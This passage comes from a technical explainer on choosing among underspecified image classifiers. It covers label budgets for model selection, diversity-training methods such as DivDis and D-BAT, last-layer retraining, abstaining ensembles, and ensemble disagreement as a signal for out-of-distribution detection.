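| Labelled images | Expected lead, pixelated images | Expected lead, ObjectNet |
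|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 points | 0.02 points |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points | 0.06 points |
| 10,000 | 5.3 points | 0.19 points |
| Unlimited | 5.4 points | 0.45 points |

If averaging gains 3 points on pixelated images, using about 120 labelled images to choose a single network is enough to beat it. This strongly supports D'Amour and colleagues' position wherever such labels are available and the models differ this much. On ObjectNet, labelling more photographs to choose among these networks would waste effort.

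The table is somewhat pessimistic, because an engineer would normally score all the networks on the same images. An unusually hard batch then lowers every score and leaves the ranking much the same. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, use a formula for the standard error of the difference between two models' mean scores:

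$$SE_{AB} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}{n}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores on single images, and $r$ is the correlation between those scores. With a correlation of 0.67, the median they cite for medical image segmentation, testing both models on the same images takes only a third as many images as using separate test sets. Even so, reducing the standard error to the typical gap between two networks on ObjectNet would take about 16,000 labelled photographs.

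Choosing the network with the highest score also makes it look more accurate than it is, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. With 1,000 ObjectNet photographs and independent errors, the chosen network would appear to lead the average network by about 3.2 points, but its true lead would be less than 0.1 points. To estimate its accuracy fairly, the engineer needs images that were not used to choose it.

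Sanchez and colleagues also add a term for variation between random seeds, which a larger test set can't reduce. In their simulations, when results varied by 1 point between seeds, claims based on a 1-point difference were unreliable regardless of the number of test images. This variation matters when comparing training methods, but not when choosing between two networks that are already trained.

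### Training heads to disagree

Labels can't help us choose a good model if every candidate has the same fault. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) shows this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. The researchers removed every training picture whose background did not match the bird, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. An ordinary ensemble of two networks was right on 34.8% of pictures in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Using labels to choose the better of the two networks raised this only to 36.0%.

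Their own method, DivDis, trains candidates that rely on different cues and then chooses between them. It needs unlabelled images from the new setting as well as the usual labelled training images. A single network has $N$ output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(C_i + \lambda_2 B_i\big) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I_{ij}$$

Here $C_i$ is the log loss of head $i$ on the labelled images, which has to stay low for every head. The term $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the predictions of heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled images:

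$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often head $i$ predicts label $a$ while head $j$ predicts label $b$, and $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are how often each head predicts its label overall. It is zero when the two predictions are statistically independent. Finally, $B_i$ is the KL divergence between the overall mix of labels that head $i$ predicts and the mix the engineer expects. It prevents a head from simply giving all the unlabelled images the same label.

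In the sheep and camel example, suppose the unlabelled photographs show each animal equally often on grass and sand. If both heads rely on the background, they always agree and their mutual information is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If one relies on the background and the other on shape, the four combinations of predictions are equally common and the mutual information is zero. If the first head relies on the background, a simple reward for disagreement would instead favour a second head that always predicts the opposite. But that second head still relies on the background, and their mutual information is again 0.69.

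To choose a head, Lee and colleagues label the images on which the heads disagree most. When two heads disagree in a two-label problem, one of them must be right, and the label shows which. With 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination in Waterbirds. In another experiment, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, a single label was enough to find the better head, compared with about 32 when the images were picked at random.

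Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are always enough. If the best head's error rate is lower than the next one's by $\Delta$, one can choose it with probability at least $1 - \delta$ using

$$m = \frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels. For two heads and 95% certainty, this gives 55 labels if the gap is 40 points and about 22,000 if it is 2 points. The formula is cautious and fewer labels will often do, but it shows why training the heads to differ makes choosing between them cheaper.

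DivDis helped less with a shortcut that arose naturally. In chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often already have a drain to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues had also balanced the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires already knowing about the shortcut.

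### Training networks one after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduce a similar method called D-BAT. It trains the first network in the ordinary way, then trains a second one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If the two networks give "sheep" probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$ on such an image, the penalty is proportional to

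$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big]$$

When the first network gives 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 if the second also gives 0.9, but 0.20 if the second gives 0.1. Rewarding disagreement on familiar images made ensembles of large networks worse. DivDis and D-BAT avoid this by rewarding disagreement only on the unlabelled images.

Pagliardini and colleagues also averaged the two networks, so their results compare choosing one network with averaging both. For each single-network score, they picked the network with the higher validation accuracy. In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital.

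| | One ordinary network | Average of two ordinary networks | One D-BAT network | Average of two D-BAT networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| OfficeHome | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from the test hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from another hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 85.9% |

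Choosing one D-BAT network worked better than averaging on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, where D-BAT had found a much better model. On OfficeHome, D-BAT made little difference and averaging worked better.

The gain on Camelyon17 was smaller when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuitable unlabelled set can also create a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to recognise as different from the training images, the second network can use the same cue as the first and reverse its answers on those images.

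Another approach, from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021), needs no unlabelled images. It penalises pairs of models whose predictions respond to the same parts of a training image, as measured by their gradients. The method can find several cues in small images, but when Lee and colleagues implemented it and doubled the width and height of the images, it recovered only the easiest cue. They also report that the later method from *Predicting Is Not Understanding* scored 82.5% on Camelyon17, compared with 90.4% for DivDis.

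### What disagreement cannot supply

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that DivDis and D-BAT both depend heavily on the choice of unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled image, because the correct model then disagrees with the shortcut everywhere. DivDis works best when the shortcut is wrong on half of them, because the correct model's predictions are then independent of the shortcut's. In experiments with joined images, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data differed from a method's best mix.

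An engineer who doesn't know the shortcut can't measure this mix. These methods therefore still require knowledge about the new setting, but an engineer can supply some of it by collecting suitable images.

The starting network's design and pre-training mattered almost as much. When Benoit and colleagues switched from the best combination to the second best, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both of their main datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was not a reliable guide to which one to use. In another experiment, with D-BAT, they changed only the unlabelled images. A simple fully connected network scored 89% with one unlabelled set and 55% with another, while a ResNet-18 scored 57% with the first and 77% with the second.

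Training more candidates did not help. On the version of Waterbirds that has no exceptions, D-BAT's best candidate scored 57.1% on the worst combination of bird and background with either two or five candidates. DivDis got worse when the number of candidates was raised to 64.

Variety alone does not ensure that any candidate model is good. For four photographs with two possible labels, one can write down seven sets of answers such that any two agree on at most two photographs and none is right on more than two. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Diverse candidates are therefore useful only if the training procedure already favours sensible ones. Benoit and colleagues' measurements are also upper limits, because they assumed that somebody always picks the best candidate.

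### Retraining the last layer

An engineer can also correct how one network uses what it has learned, rather than choose between whole models. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed training a network as usual, then freezing everything except its last layer and retraining that layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. For Waterbirds, the set would contain as many waterbirds on land as on water.

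In the earlier model with two weights, the prediction was $as + bg$, where $s$ is the score for shape and $g$ the score for background. In a balanced set the background does not help predict the animal, so retraining moves $b$ towards zero and the model relies on shape. But this works only if the frozen part of the network computes a useful score for shape. If the background was enough to classify every training image, the network may not have learned one.

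Lee and colleagues tested this difficult case on Waterbirds and CelebA, after removing all the training images that broke the pattern. DivDis did better with four labelled images from the new setting than last-layer retraining did with 128. Retraining uses the labels to set many weights, whereas DivDis uses them only to choose between two heads. But DivDis also used many unlabelled images from the new setting, so the comparison does not show that it needs less information overall.

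Most shortcuts have some exceptions in the training data. In the ordinary version of Waterbirds, about 5% of training pictures show a bird against a mismatched background, and methods that learn from such exceptions can do well. On the ordinary version of CelebA, accuracy on the worst-served group was 55.0% for DivDis and 81.1% for JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples that the first network got wrong. However, JTT's settings had been tuned using group labels. When the settings were tuned only for average accuracy, JTT's score fell to 40.6%, while DivDis's stayed the same.

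Retraining the last layer on balanced data has the same drawback, because somebody has to label the groups. LaBonte and colleagues have since tried to avoid this by retraining on images for which a network's predictions change when some of its units are switched off.

### Declining to answer

When there is no good way to choose a model, an ensemble can withhold its prediction on inputs where its members disagree and pass those inputs to a person. Black and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2021 that applies a statistical test to the members' votes. The ensemble gives the most popular label only if its lead over the next label is unlikely to be due to chance.

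With ten members and the usual 5% threshold, a vote of nine to one passes, because ten flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. A vote of eight to two does not pass, because coin flips would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. An ensemble of five, the usual size, could never pass, because even a unanimous vote would happen by chance 6% of the time.

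The test makes answers more consistent, so if an engineer retrained all the members with new seeds, the new ensemble would rarely contradict the old one when both answered. But a consistent answer can be wrong, as happens with the training procedure that produces a background network in 60% of runs. On photographs with reversed backgrounds, an ensemble of ten would give no answer about 95% of the time, as it should. An ensemble of 200 would have enough votes for the test to detect the 60% majority, and would give the wrong label about 79% of the time.

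Agreement is therefore evidence that the training procedure reliably gives an answer, and says little about whether the answer is right.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar images

Disagreement is also a weaker warning of unfamiliar inputs than one might expect. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of images from outside those classes. The images were ordinary photographs, medical images or random noise.

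They measured uncertainty by entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, and disagreement by how much the entropy of the average prediction exceeds the members' mean entropy:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

For each measure, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted the unfamiliar ones it also accepted, so a lower count is better.

| Measure | Unfamiliar images accepted, mean over nine collections |
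|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 62.1% |
| Disagreement between five networks | 78.8% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 58.0% |
| Mean entropy of the five networks | 57.5% |
| Energy of one network | 47.7% |
| Mean energy of the five networks | 43.4% |

Disagreement among the ensemble's members did worse than the entropy of a single network, although it took five times as much computation. The ensemble was still useful, because averaging its members' entropy or energy worked better than using the same measure from one network. Energy is a score computed from a network's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities.

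Xia and Bouganis explain that networks can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. Suppose two networks both give two labels equal probability on an unfamiliar image. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, the highest possible for two labels, but their disagreement is zero. On a familiar image, they might give the correct label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6. The entropy of their average falls to 0.53, even though their disagreement rises to 0.10. This fits Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement adds little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

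Disagreement between members was the best of the entropy-based measures on one collection, ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that a trained network got confidently wrong. Each member's own uncertainty is a poor warning of error on such images, so differences between members are more useful.

Training an ensemble's members to disagree on unlabelled images may help in such cases. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this method, called D-BAT, with ensembles of four networks. They trained the ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, used images from the other five as the unlabelled set, and then tested them on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave some label a probability above 0.9 on these unfamiliar images, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate on familiar images, at 91.2% compared with 92%.
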